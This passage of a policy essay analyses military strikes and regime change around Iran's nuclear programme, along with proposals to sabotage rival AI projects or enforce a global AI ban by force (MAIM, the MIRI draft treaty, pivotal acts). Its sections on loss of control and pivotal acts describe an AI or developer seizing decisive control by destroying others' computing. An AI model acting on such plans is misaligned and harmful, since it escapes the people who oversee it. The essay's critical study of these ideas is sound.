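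Inspectors had planned to visit a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency has no proof that Iran is building a bomb, but it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted material. As after Osirak, bombing destroyed equipment and left outsiders knowing less about what remained.

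Analysts disagree about the result. In *The Iran War at Six Months* (Cook, Hoffman and Ewers 2026), a collection of short assessments, Ed Husain argues that the Arabian Peninsula is safer because Iran has lost much of its military and nuclear capacity, at least for now. Steven Cook replies in effect that Iran has a stronger reason than ever to build a weapon. Both could be right, since the bombing may have limited what Iran can do this year while strengthening its leaders' desire to build a weapon later. So far diplomats have not used the delay to reach a lasting agreement.

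War could resume. In early December the United States was still blockading Iranian ports. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reported that two tankers had recently struck mines in the strait. Trump said in late November any new attack would include Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz, but Sky News Arabia's *عراقجي* quotes him as adding that the United States had seen no real activity there.

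On 9 November Iran offered to readmit inspectors within two days if Washington accepted its terms, but on 11 November Rezaei said that no enriched uranium would leave the country. American voters may have more influence than Iranian voters on what happens next. They have given the Democrats control of Congress from January, which could make it harder for Trump to resume the war.

### When killing a leader brings down a regime

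Decapitation means killing or capturing a regime's leaders in the hope that the regime falls or changes course. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime outlasted the dictator in 92% of cases. But a natural death often gives a regime time to prepare, so this figure may overstate how well regimes survive an attack on their leaders.

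The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken provide better evidence on violent deaths. They studied nearly 300 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, comparing those that killed the leader with those that failed. Whether an attempt succeeds is partly luck, so the two groups should be similar in other ways, which reduces the selection effect. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an assassin killed an autocrat than after an assassin failed.

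Jones and Olken's result is the strongest statistical evidence for decapitation, but it applies poorly to an air war. Most of the assassins were individuals or small domestic groups, and weeks of foreign bombing did not usually accompany successful assassinations. Chatham House argues that a foreign attack lets an unpopular regime present itself as the defender of the nation and makes its opponents reluctant to protest. Jones and Olken's result also implies that most autocracies remain in place after the autocrat's death.

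Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Does Decapitation Work for Regime Change?* (2026) proposes three conditions under which killing leaders can topple a regime. Power must depend on the leader personally, the people who control the armed forces must be losing commitment to the regime, and there must be no tested way to choose a successor. Heavy military pressure also helps, as does having someone ready to act when the leader dies. For example, the officers who tried to kill Adolf Hitler in July 1944 had also prepared to take over Berlin with the reserve army.

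The Soviet Union met none of the three conditions when Joseph Stalin died in 1953, and the Communist Party stayed in power. But within a few years, Stalin's successors released prisoners and reversed important policies. Because a regime can survive its leader and still change a great deal, it is too early to know what Khamenei's death will do to Iran in the long run.

The article's only clear case of collapse is Nazi Germany, where resistance ended within days of Hitler's suicide. By then Soviet troops were in central Berlin and the Western Allies had overrun much of the country. His death may have hastened the surrender, but the regime was about to fall anyway. The three conditions are plausible, but they come from a few cases whose outcomes were already known.

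### Why Libya fragmented and Iran hardened

Rebel fighters took Tripoli from Gaddafi, with NATO's help, two months before he died. Killing him ended the last resistance and prevented a trial. It did not bring down the regime, although Libya is often cited as a regime that collapsed with its leader.

The clearest difference between the two countries is that Libya had rebels fighting on the ground. Within weeks of the first protests, they held Benghazi and much of Misrata and had a council that foreign governments could recognise. NATO aircraft could destroy the tanks in front of them, allowing them to advance. Iranian protesters held no territory and were mostly unarmed, and the regime had killed thousands of them weeks before the war. According to Prieur, the United States and Israel briefly considered supporting a Kurdish incursion but seem to have dropped the idea.

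Another difference is that Iran has had no defections comparable to those in Libya, where military units in the east and the interior minister deserted Gaddafi early. Gaddafi feared coups, so he had kept the regular army weak and relied on better-equipped brigades, some of them under his sons.

Prieur explains why soldiers stay loyal. Conscripts have friends and relatives among the protesters, while volunteers often join out of belief or for material reward. The Revolutionary Guards and the Basij are mostly volunteers. Guards officers can gain political influence and business opportunities as they rise, and Basij members have an advantage in university admissions and some government jobs. Many have also taken part in earlier crackdowns, so they might expect punishment if the regime fell. Bombing could kill some of these men, but it gave the rest no safe way to change sides.

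Iran had also prepared for the loss of its leaders. After American forces quickly defeated Saddam Hussein's centralised army in 2003, the Guards developed a "mosaic" defence. In 2008 they reorganised into 31 provincial commands, each with its own intelligence and supplies and the authority to act if it lost contact with Tehran. This structure kept Iranian forces fighting after the first strikes, though it may also make local commanders harder for anyone to control later.

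Iran had a procedure for replacing its ruler and used it within nine days, while Libya had no comparable procedure. Gaddafi had banned political parties, governed without a constitution and for most of his rule claimed to hold no formal office. After his death, Libyans had to create a government while persuading the brigades to obey it.

Two countries are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. Iran also has more than ten times Libya's population, and its attackers had no allied army on the ground. But the differences reinforced one another. Iranian officers had less reason to defect because there were no rebels to join, and because they didn't defect, the Guards could protect the Assembly while it met and chose a successor.

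The war's effect on Iran's government is also uncertain. Khamenei was 86 and ailing, and CSIS's *Why Decapitation Will Not Solve the United States’ Iran Problem* suggests that his natural death might have offered a chance to change the country's direction. The war removed some of the people who might have used that chance. In March, for example, Israel killed Ali Larijani, whom Prieur considers the most moderate of Iran's leaders, though only by their standards. But the regime had just massacred protesters, and the Guards would probably have had great influence over any succession. In the decision rule's terms, the chance of unaccountable rule in Iran was already very high without force, so the war has to be judged mainly on whether it reduced the nuclear danger enough to justify the deaths and economic damage.

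Accountable government can follow an air war. NATO bombed Serbia in 1999, and Serbs removed President Slobodan Milosevic the following year after he tried to steal an election. Prieur credits the election, the skilful protest movement Otpor and American support for the opposition more than the bombing. Serbia also had opposition parties and was far less repressive than Iran.

Serbia's opposition had candidates and local officials who could take office when Milosevic fell. A regime built entirely around one man is vulnerable to his death, but it usually prevents such people from organising, so few institutions are left to govern afterwards. In Germany in 1945, foreign armies governed instead. An intervener that refuses to occupy a country has to rely on whoever is already organised there, which meant the brigades in Libya and the Revolutionary Guards in Iran.

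## Proposals to sabotage or strike a rival state's AI project

The most developed proposal for attacking AI projects is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which would leave every government in place, including the target's. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. MAIM is meant to deter a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

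### How MAIM is supposed to work

The case for sabotage or strikes rests on two dangers. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could invent weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even find a way to disable their nuclear forces. The state could also lose control of the system, which would threaten people everywhere. Either danger gives rivals a strong reason to stop the project early, and they cannot rely on the builder's promise to use the system peacefully.

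Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect the crisis to come with an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A small lead could then grow very quickly. If the leader's systems do a year's worth of research every month and a rival starts its own recursion six months later, the leader will by then have gained about six years of ordinary progress.

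The responses form an escalation ladder. States would first spy on a rival's project, then covertly disrupt it, then attack it openly by cyber or physical means, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the target a chance to back down and shows it that the attacker is willing to go further.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage already exists, because large data centres are hard to hide or protect. They want states to make this threat more predictable by telling one another which projects they would attack, learning to distinguish those projects from ordinary AI services, and building data centres far from cities. They also want states to accept inspections and avoid fortifying their projects so heavily that rivals panic.

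Hendrycks and Khoja expect a political order with several great powers, none of which can dominate the others. They hope it would hold off a dangerous race for some years, until states can verify one another's behaviour by agreement. They see the threat of sabotage as a way to get wary governments to negotiate. A one-party state could meet every condition for such an order.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear programme, though most of the attacks they describe would be preventive rather than pre-emptive. They also argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. That claim is easier to accept when recursive self-improvement is under way than when a company has only bought the chips.

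### Can outsiders see what a project is doing?

To stop a dangerous AI project, a state first has to recognise it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) doubts that the United States or China could do this reliably. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but a new algorithm may matter as much and is harder to observe. Senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, which had cost considerably less than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure.

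Arnold distinguishes two errors. In the first, analysts mistake a national cloud-computing scheme for a bid to build superintelligence, and their government may attack it. In the second, they miss a real bid until it is too late. Fear of the second error makes the first more likely, because a government that thinks it could lose everything by waiting will act on weaker evidence.

Because real bids for dominance are rare, false alarms are a serious problem even for good analysts. In a hypothetical example, 5 out of 100 large projects are real bids. Analysts flag 90% of these and 10% of the harmless projects, which gives 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, so about two in three alarms are false.

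Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but argue that it would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence. They propose adding inspections and ways to verify where chips are, which would help if rivals accepted them. *Refining MAIM*, part of a single-author series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that does not speak for the institute as a whole, calls this plan circular. A state is supposed to demand inspections by threatening to attack dangerous projects, but without inspections it may not know which projects are dangerous. It might have to threaten something else instead, such as assets unrelated to AI.

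Inspections reduce false alarms only if governments are willing to believe the findings. In 2003, a US-led coalition invaded Iraq even though inspectors had reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

### Where is the red line?

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that AI research has no trigger for retaliation as clear as the launch of a nuclear weapon. A country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which looks worth a war, a tactic strategists call "salami slicing".

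Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line, and say that a huge number of AI systems designing the next generation without human help would clearly justify disruption. They also say deterrence doesn't need precise limits. American generals have warned that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no enemy has tested them by taking down the American power grid. Courts also enforce rules without precise limits, such as those requiring "reasonable" conduct.

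The comparison with courts is imperfect because MAIM has no independent judge to decide what was reasonable and no way for the loser to appeal. The state that feels threatened decides whether its rival's conduct justifies an attack, and then carries it out. Talks between governments could narrow disagreements about what is reasonable in advance, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, but the attacker would still make the decision itself.

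A recursion might also move too fast for anyone to notice and respond, according to MIRI's writer, who calls it the latest possible moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, and that if those projections are wrong, inspections would let states agree on an earlier threshold for acting.

The MIRI essay proposes drawing the line earlier, by limiting the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are easier to observe than what a model can do. The essay also suggests offering rivals a share of the benefits of AI as well as threatening them. It acknowledges that such limits would delay useful AI along with dangerous AI. An earlier line would also weaken the claim that any particular attack was necessary. A half-built data centre has harmed nobody, and an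 attacker would have to show that this one would otherwise have led to catastrophe.

### Would sabotage stop a project or delay it?

After sabotage, developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model, rebuild what they lost or move their work elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney think future projects may also spread across many sites or go underground. A MIRI writer has taken part in war games in which the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed the projects but never stopped AI development. A few games are weak evidence about real states, because the games' designers decide how well each attack works.

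Even a credible threat might not deter a rival state. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, that a state that gives in loses its AI programme, so it has little more to lose by defying the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this point in their reply.

Some algebra shows how much depends on this. Let V be the value of winning the race, s the chance that sabotage stops the project, K any loss the attack causes beyond the project itself, and B the value to a state of stopping voluntarily. A state that races can expect

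(1 − s)V − sK

and the threat deters it only if B is larger. Suppose V is 100 and sabotage works half the time. If the attack destroys only the project, K is zero and racing is worth 50. A state that values stopping at 30 will therefore race. To deter it, the attacker would have to raise K above 40, which means threatening to damage much more than the project.

Deterrence can work by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, or by punishment, which threatens to harm the actor even if the action succeeds. MIRI's writer notes that denial is usually more stable, but fears that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would have to rely on punishment because sabotage cannot guarantee that a rival's project will fail.

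Hendrycks and Khoja do not claim that MAIM has to stop every project. A determined state would have to spend heavily to protect its data centres, leaving less for research. If it refused talks and kept going after several smaller attacks, its rivals would have better evidence of its intentions. They also doubt that sabotage is as weak as critics think. The largest data centres give off so much heat that they are hard to bury, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough that powerful states could block it for months or years.

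Their best answer may be to raise B. If a state that stops can verify that its rivals have stopped too, stopping is worth more, and the attacker needs to threaten less. But then much of the state's reason to stop comes from the agreement rather than the threat, and a state that expects its rivals to cheat will place very little value on the agreement.

### Would the attack lead to a war?

Attacks on AI projects could be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might hold back because they considered even American dominance a smaller risk than nuclear war, in which case the threat behind MAIM would not be credible.

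In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr restates the concerns that he and his RAND colleagues had raised earlier. He argues that neither side could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that each government would watch the other with near paranoia. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because it depends on everyone remaining able to strike first, while the nuclear powers were fairly safe because neither could destroy the other's forces in a first strike.

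Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM would disrupt a project before it could be used, so they think critics are wrong to hold it to the same conditions. They also say the danger of war comes from the AI race. States that fear a rival's superintelligence will consider attacking with or without a doctrine, and a known ladder of responses gives them options to try before missile strikes. Countries with weak AI industries, such as Russia, might otherwise prefer outright war.

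How persuasive this is depends on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. If one breakthrough could give a country total control, governments would feel pressure to strike with or without MAIM, and agreed warnings might well help. Mazarr instead expects many uneven advances, none of them decisive. In that case, the threats would create a crisis that might not otherwise occur.

He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep pace in research and make their societies more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI systems and infrastructure harder to knock out. This is almost the reverse of MAIM, under which states would leave their projects exposed. Resilience would protect against a mistaken attack, but it would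 also protect a reckless project from a justified one.

### What CNAS recommended, and what the press reported

The American debate about such attacks became more public in August 2026, when CNAS published its study of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks. One of its nine recommendations is a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene against China's AGI effort. CNAS wants the government to consider whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or physical force would be feasible. Its other recommendations include talks with China, better ways to track AI progress, and preparations to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

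The study also gives reasons for caution. China's AI community is not focused on AGI the way Silicon Valley is, and might never be. A state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military strength, which sometimes wouldn't work. If progress is gradual and hard to see, governments may not know which phase of the race they are in. All three points weaken the case for an early strike.

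Press coverage focused on force. The South China Morning Post, as quoted in the Quick Luddite Notes blog post *Look who wants to start another war!*, put military strikes in its headline. It reported that Jacob Stokes of CNAS told an online event that agencies including the Department of Defense should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. The newspaper listed espionage and strikes on Chinese data centres among those measures. A computer-generated summary in OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) then described the study itself as suggesting strikes.

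Studying whether a strike could work is different from recommending one, and an exercise might persuade officials not to try. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes similar exercises run by RAND, in which participants respond to an AGI crisis under a simulated national security adviser. An exercise would be most useful for the aftermath claim if it continued past the strike and made players decide what happens to America's own AI project the next day and who has the authority to limit it.

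### Damage to real data centres

Data centres came under attack in two wars in 2026, although no attacker was trying to halt a dangerous AI project. In March, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain by striking close to it. The attacks interrupted cloud services in the region, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to its data centres elsewhere. Customers with copies of their data in another country could recover far more easily than those without.

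Amazon runs data centres on several continents, so the damage in the Gulf could not have stopped its AI work. Yandex, the Russian internet company whose facilities were also attacked that year, likewise spreads its computing over several sites. When companies like these lose one building, they lose capacity and perhaps some data, but they keep their staff, software and other buildings.

A superintelligence project could be easier to disrupt than a regional cloud service in some ways and harder in others. Training the most capable models takes an enormous number of chips working together, so a developer that lost its largest site might not find another of the same size. An attacker trying to stop the project would also choose its targets for that purpose and might strike again after repairs. But the project would matter more to its government than a cloud service, so the government would spend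 more to protect and rebuild it. The attacks of 2026 show that data centres are easy to damage, but not that a state can keep a determined rival from building AI.

### After the strike

After a successful strike, the target's government would still be in office and would have just suffered an attack on its territory, while the striker's own AI project would continue. Averages from studies of regime change are weak evidence about this situation because those studies cover cases where rulers were overthrown, mostly in weak states.

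Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer comparison, because they too aim to stop a technical project, they usually leave the ruler in power, and their results depend heavily on what the scientists still know. Iraq's programme became larger and more secret after the Osirak raid, while Syria did not rebuild the reactor destroyed in 2007. After the attacks on Iran, inspectors lost track of highly enriched uranium. An AI project may be even harder to track after an attack, because engineers can copy a trained model, whereas somebody has to physically move and store enriched uranium.

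An attack could also leave outsiders knowing less about the targeted country's AI work. Arnold notes that leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, which lets foreigners examine them. After a strike, the Chinese government would have good reason to end this practice and put the companies under military supervision. An American government might do the same to its own companies after a Chinese attack. In either country, it would be harder to question the AI programme, and officials could accuse critics of helping the enemy.

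Voters cannot hold their government accountable for sabotage if they do not know that it ordered the operation. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out an act of sabotage, because the risk deters either way. They may be right about deterrence, but a leader who secretly ruined a training run might never have to explain the evidence behind the decision, even if that evidence was wrong. Begin, by contrast, had to defend the Osirak raid in an election three weeks later.

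The larger danger is that the strike removes the only rival able to limit the striker. This is an inference from MAIM's premises, which neither its critics nor its supporters draw outright. If sole control of superintelligence would let one state dominate all the others, a state that disables its rival's project and continues its own moves closer to that position. Its promise to use the system peacefully deserves no more trust than its rival's did. Israel set a small-scale precedent when it destroyed Iraq's reactor while keeping its own closed to inspectors.

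The invented chances below show why the same strike can look different from inside and outside the country that carries it out.

| | Without an American strike | After an American strike |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that China alone controls superintelligence | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that the United States alone controls it | 20% | 40% |
| Chance that one of them does | 40% | 45% |

For an American who fears only Chinese dominance, the risk falls by 15 percentage points. For an Indian or a Brazilian, who could vote in neither country, the chance of living under a single dominant power rises by five points. Even the American has reason to worry. Elections and courts restrain a president partly because he needs many people's cooperation, and a government with a superintelligence might need far fewer people. A paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, described in the Washington Examiner's *Mutually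 assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, concludes that a race to superintelligence would itself risk undermining liberal democracy. A successful strike would not remove that risk if the country that struck kept developing superintelligence.

Several things could keep the striker from gaining a monopoly. The target might recover, or it might steal the striker's model. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal American models under current security. Third countries might sabotage the striker's project, which is how MAIM is supposed to work. And if Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual and uneven, no state may gain the kind of control that MAIM is meant to prevent. But his argument also weakens the case for attacking. Anyone who justifies a strike by the danger of a foreign monopoly has to take the danger of a domestic one equally seriously.

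The striker could reduce the danger by stopping its own project at the same limit it enforced on its rival and letting foreign inspectors check. It would have to accept these terms before the strike, while the rival could still bargain for them. Afterwards, the striker alone would decide whether to give up the advantage it had gone to war to secure.

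## Proposals to enforce a worldwide AI ban by force

A state that destroys a rival's AI project and keeps its own may take the rival's place. A worldwide ban would remove that opportunity by stopping everyone's projects, including those of the states enforcing it. The United States offered a similar bargain on atomic weapons in 1946. The talks failed partly because the negotiators disagreed over who would disarm first and who could escape punishment.

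### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, a new international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. The idea came from a committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Its members thought inspection alone would fail because an inspector at a national plant would have to guess what the owners intended. If only the authority could enrich uranium, any national enrichment plant would break the rules, regardless of its purpose.

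Baruch added a demand for swift and certain punishment, and he insisted that no member of the Security Council should be able to protect a violator with its veto. Acheson thought this would ruin any chance of Soviet agreement, since punishing the Soviet Union would mean war with it.

The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its knowledge, but only after the controls were working and states had settled the penalties. Until then it would remain the only atomic power. It exploded two bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll that July, during the talks. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months and work out controls later. He also refused to give up the veto.

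Soviet leaders had reasons to refuse the American plan even if Baruch was sincere. Most UN members sided with the United States and would probably have outvoted the Soviet Union in the authority. Foreign inspectors would have travelled through a closed country and learned where its factories were. If Congress had refused to carry out the last stage, the Soviet Union would have given up its programme while America kept its bombs. But Joseph Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he might have rejected any plan that stopped it. In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American approach, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

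### Russell's case for threatening war

In articles and speeches between 1945 and 1948, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the Western powers should use the American monopoly on atomic weapons, while it lasted, to press the Soviet Union to accept international control of them, and should threaten war if it refused. He reasoned that two hostile powers with atomic bombs would sooner or later fight, and that this would be far worse than a war in which only one side had them. He expected Stalin to give way, but in a 1948 letter he said war would be worth fighting even if Soviet armies overran Western Europe, with terrible results. He later denied having held such views, then admitted to them in a 1959 BBC interview, when he was president of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament.

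No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the Soviet test, but that doesn't show the danger was small. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year from 1949 to 2026, the world would have had about a 46% chance of avoiding one (0.99⁷⁷ ≈ 0.46). At 5% a year, the chance of avoiding one would have been about 2%, so the record counts against Russell's belief that war was almost bound to come. That belief made an immediate war seem less harmful than waiting.

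In his 1950 essay *The Future of Mankind*, Russell also addressed who should rule afterwards. He preferred American supremacy to Soviet supremacy because he thought Americans had more respect for freedom of thought and inquiry. This was a judgement about American habits at the time, and it gave people elsewhere no way to remove a world authority that lost them.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made a more general case for world control of dangerous technology. He asked what would have happened if anyone could make an atomic bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A few people would have used such bombs, and governments could hardly have confiscated all the glass.

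His hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and no world body can reliably settle problems that involve vital national interests. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question.

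If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, general protection requires far more preventive policing within countries and far stronger global government. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI systems sort the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* presents this argument as a "pro tanto" reason for more surveillance, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh. According to a passage quoted in the forum discussion *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

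Bostrom concedes that these powers could lead to tyranny. A despot could use total surveillance against opponents, and a majority could use it to impose its moral views on everyone else. A world government would be further from the people it governs than national governments. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, political progress might end, because no independent country would be left to try something better.

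The institutions that would prevent the catastrophe would also make a bad government very hard to remove, because people who organise against a government need some privacy, and many need a foreign country to flee to. Bostrom suggests that even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the destruction of whole regions. He is probably right, but a government that wants surveillance powers has a strong incentive to say they are necessary even when they are not.

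### An air strike on behalf of a treaty

Yudkowsky's 2023 call for a worldwide ban backed by air strikes applies this kind of argument to AI. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he also argues that governments should put preventing extinction by AI ahead of preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

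Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky was asking readers to fear a hypothetical disaster more than the nuclear war his policy might cause. This objection is incomplete because a nuclear war is also hypothetical. The two risks have to be compared, and Yudkowsky thinks extinction is the likely result if nobody stops the research. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* made the more damaging point that attacks to enforce the ban could fall on countries that never signed any agreement.

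The essay does not explain who would weigh the intelligence, order the strike or answer for a mistake. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, have since written a draft treaty that does.

### The limits in the draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban led by the United States and China. It measures training by the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs (FLOP).

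| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Permitted training with more than 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it in writing |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

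Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A hidden cluster just within the limit could therefore pass 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Some existing models exceed the upper limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

Limits on computing power would not be enough, because better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this amount falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years and would not be monitored at all. They therefore propose restricting research as well. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers and penalise forbidden work. American and Chinese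 officials could interview scientists and place auditors in some organisations.

### Who decides under the draft treaty

An Executive Council would hold political control and act by consensus. Its initial members would be the United States and China, and it could later admit others. A technical body under a director-general would coordinate the monitoring, and each council member could veto the body's decisions. The United States and China would also run their own verification and receive everything the technical body learned.

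Any treaty member may request an inspection of a suspected site. The council must approve it unanimously, and the host country must then admit inspectors within 24 hours. The text makes no exception for a council member under suspicion, so either power could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it.

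Under the draft, any member with credible evidence of a serious violation may take "Protective Actions" without a vote. These include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the member must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The member must publish its reasons, targets and conditions for stopping as soon as security permits. The draft forbids regime change, annexation and permanent occupation. Other members promise not to retaliate.

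Members are to assume that any unauthorised development beyond the limits is an attempt to build a superintelligence, so the attacker doesn't have to prove it. Acheson and Lilienthal's committee would similarly have treated any national enrichment plant as a violation. A rule like this would have settled arguments about Iraq's intentions in 2003, but not about whether its weapons existed.

A treaty member that objects to another's conduct, including a misuse of force, notifies the accused state, which has five days to explain itself. If that doesn't resolve the matter, the complaint goes to the council. If the council finds that an attack was unjustified, it can order more monitoring, make the attacker give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. But here too the council apparently needs the consent of both the United States and China, even when one of them is the accused. No court has a role,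 and a country outside the treaty has no right to file a complaint.

A member can leave the treaty with 12 months' notice. In that time it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and other members may still attack it later if it works towards superintelligence. The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might lift the restrictions after researchers have had years of success in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But the treaty doesn't include this condition, and amendments need the council's consensus.

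The only sunset clause, a rule that ends a power on a fixed date unless somebody renews it, covers emergency changes to the technical limits. These changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. A similar clause for the whole ban might encourage states to prepare for a race starting the day it expired. But the authority to use force could expire separately while the limits on training stayed in place.

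### A pivotal act by one developer

Some researchers doubted that governments would agree to a ban in time. They argued that the first group to build a safe and very capable AI should use it to stop every other dangerous project. They called this a pivotal act. Yudkowsky's example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued against this in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company that plans to destroy its competitors' hardware has to hire people willing to do it, and those people may not trust one another or their employer. Once competitors learn of the plan, they have reason to race ahead and take more risks. If the company gets the technology, it will feel pressure to use it before somebody stops the company. The AI might also be less safe than its makers believe.

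Critch agrees that the world should not let unsafe projects continue, and he supports developing ways to disable hardware in an emergency. He objects to AI companies holding that power. He thinks a company could show influential outsiders what its systems can do, and they could then help bring in regulation.

One commenter answered that people who favour a pivotal act have usually given up on persuading such outsiders, and that telling them stopping AI is the UN's job doesn't help if they can't make the UN care. Others added that a pivotal act, even if unlikely to succeed, might be more likely to succeed than regulation. This disagreement is partly about evidence, some of which has emerged since 2022. Governments now discuss AI risk far more seriously, but none has agreed to a ban like the one Scher and colleagues describe.

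In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed spreading the work across many institutions. For example, several states and companies might build a network of devices that could use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked in reply about the "world global dictatorship" that would run these devices, and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. He said he talked of burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are. Another commenter pointed out that the network might have to fire into China or Russia, perhaps because of a false alarm.

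Yudkowsky is right that sharing enforcement among institutions does not make it voluntary for everyone else, but the number of institutions still affects accountability. If several states each control part of the network, one of them can refuse to fire. A company that had destroyed everyone else's chips would have the only advanced AI left and would not answer to voters.

### Would consent and shared command have helped?

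A government that signs the MIRI draft agrees in advance that others may attack it if it breaks the rules. Such consent can mean little. When King Akitoye of Lagos accepted similar terms in 1852, he owed Britain his throne, and his subjects had no say. Consent means more when a government could safely refuse and its people can replace it. The United States and China could both safely refuse the MIRI draft, though Chinese voters cannot replace their government. A small country facing sanctions from both might not feel free to refuse.

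The draft's ban on occupation and regime change responds to real failures, but similar limits did not stop Britain from annexing Lagos or the air war in Libya from going beyond its UN mandate. For such limits to work, somebody must be able to stop a mission that exceeds them, and under the draft that would have to be the council.

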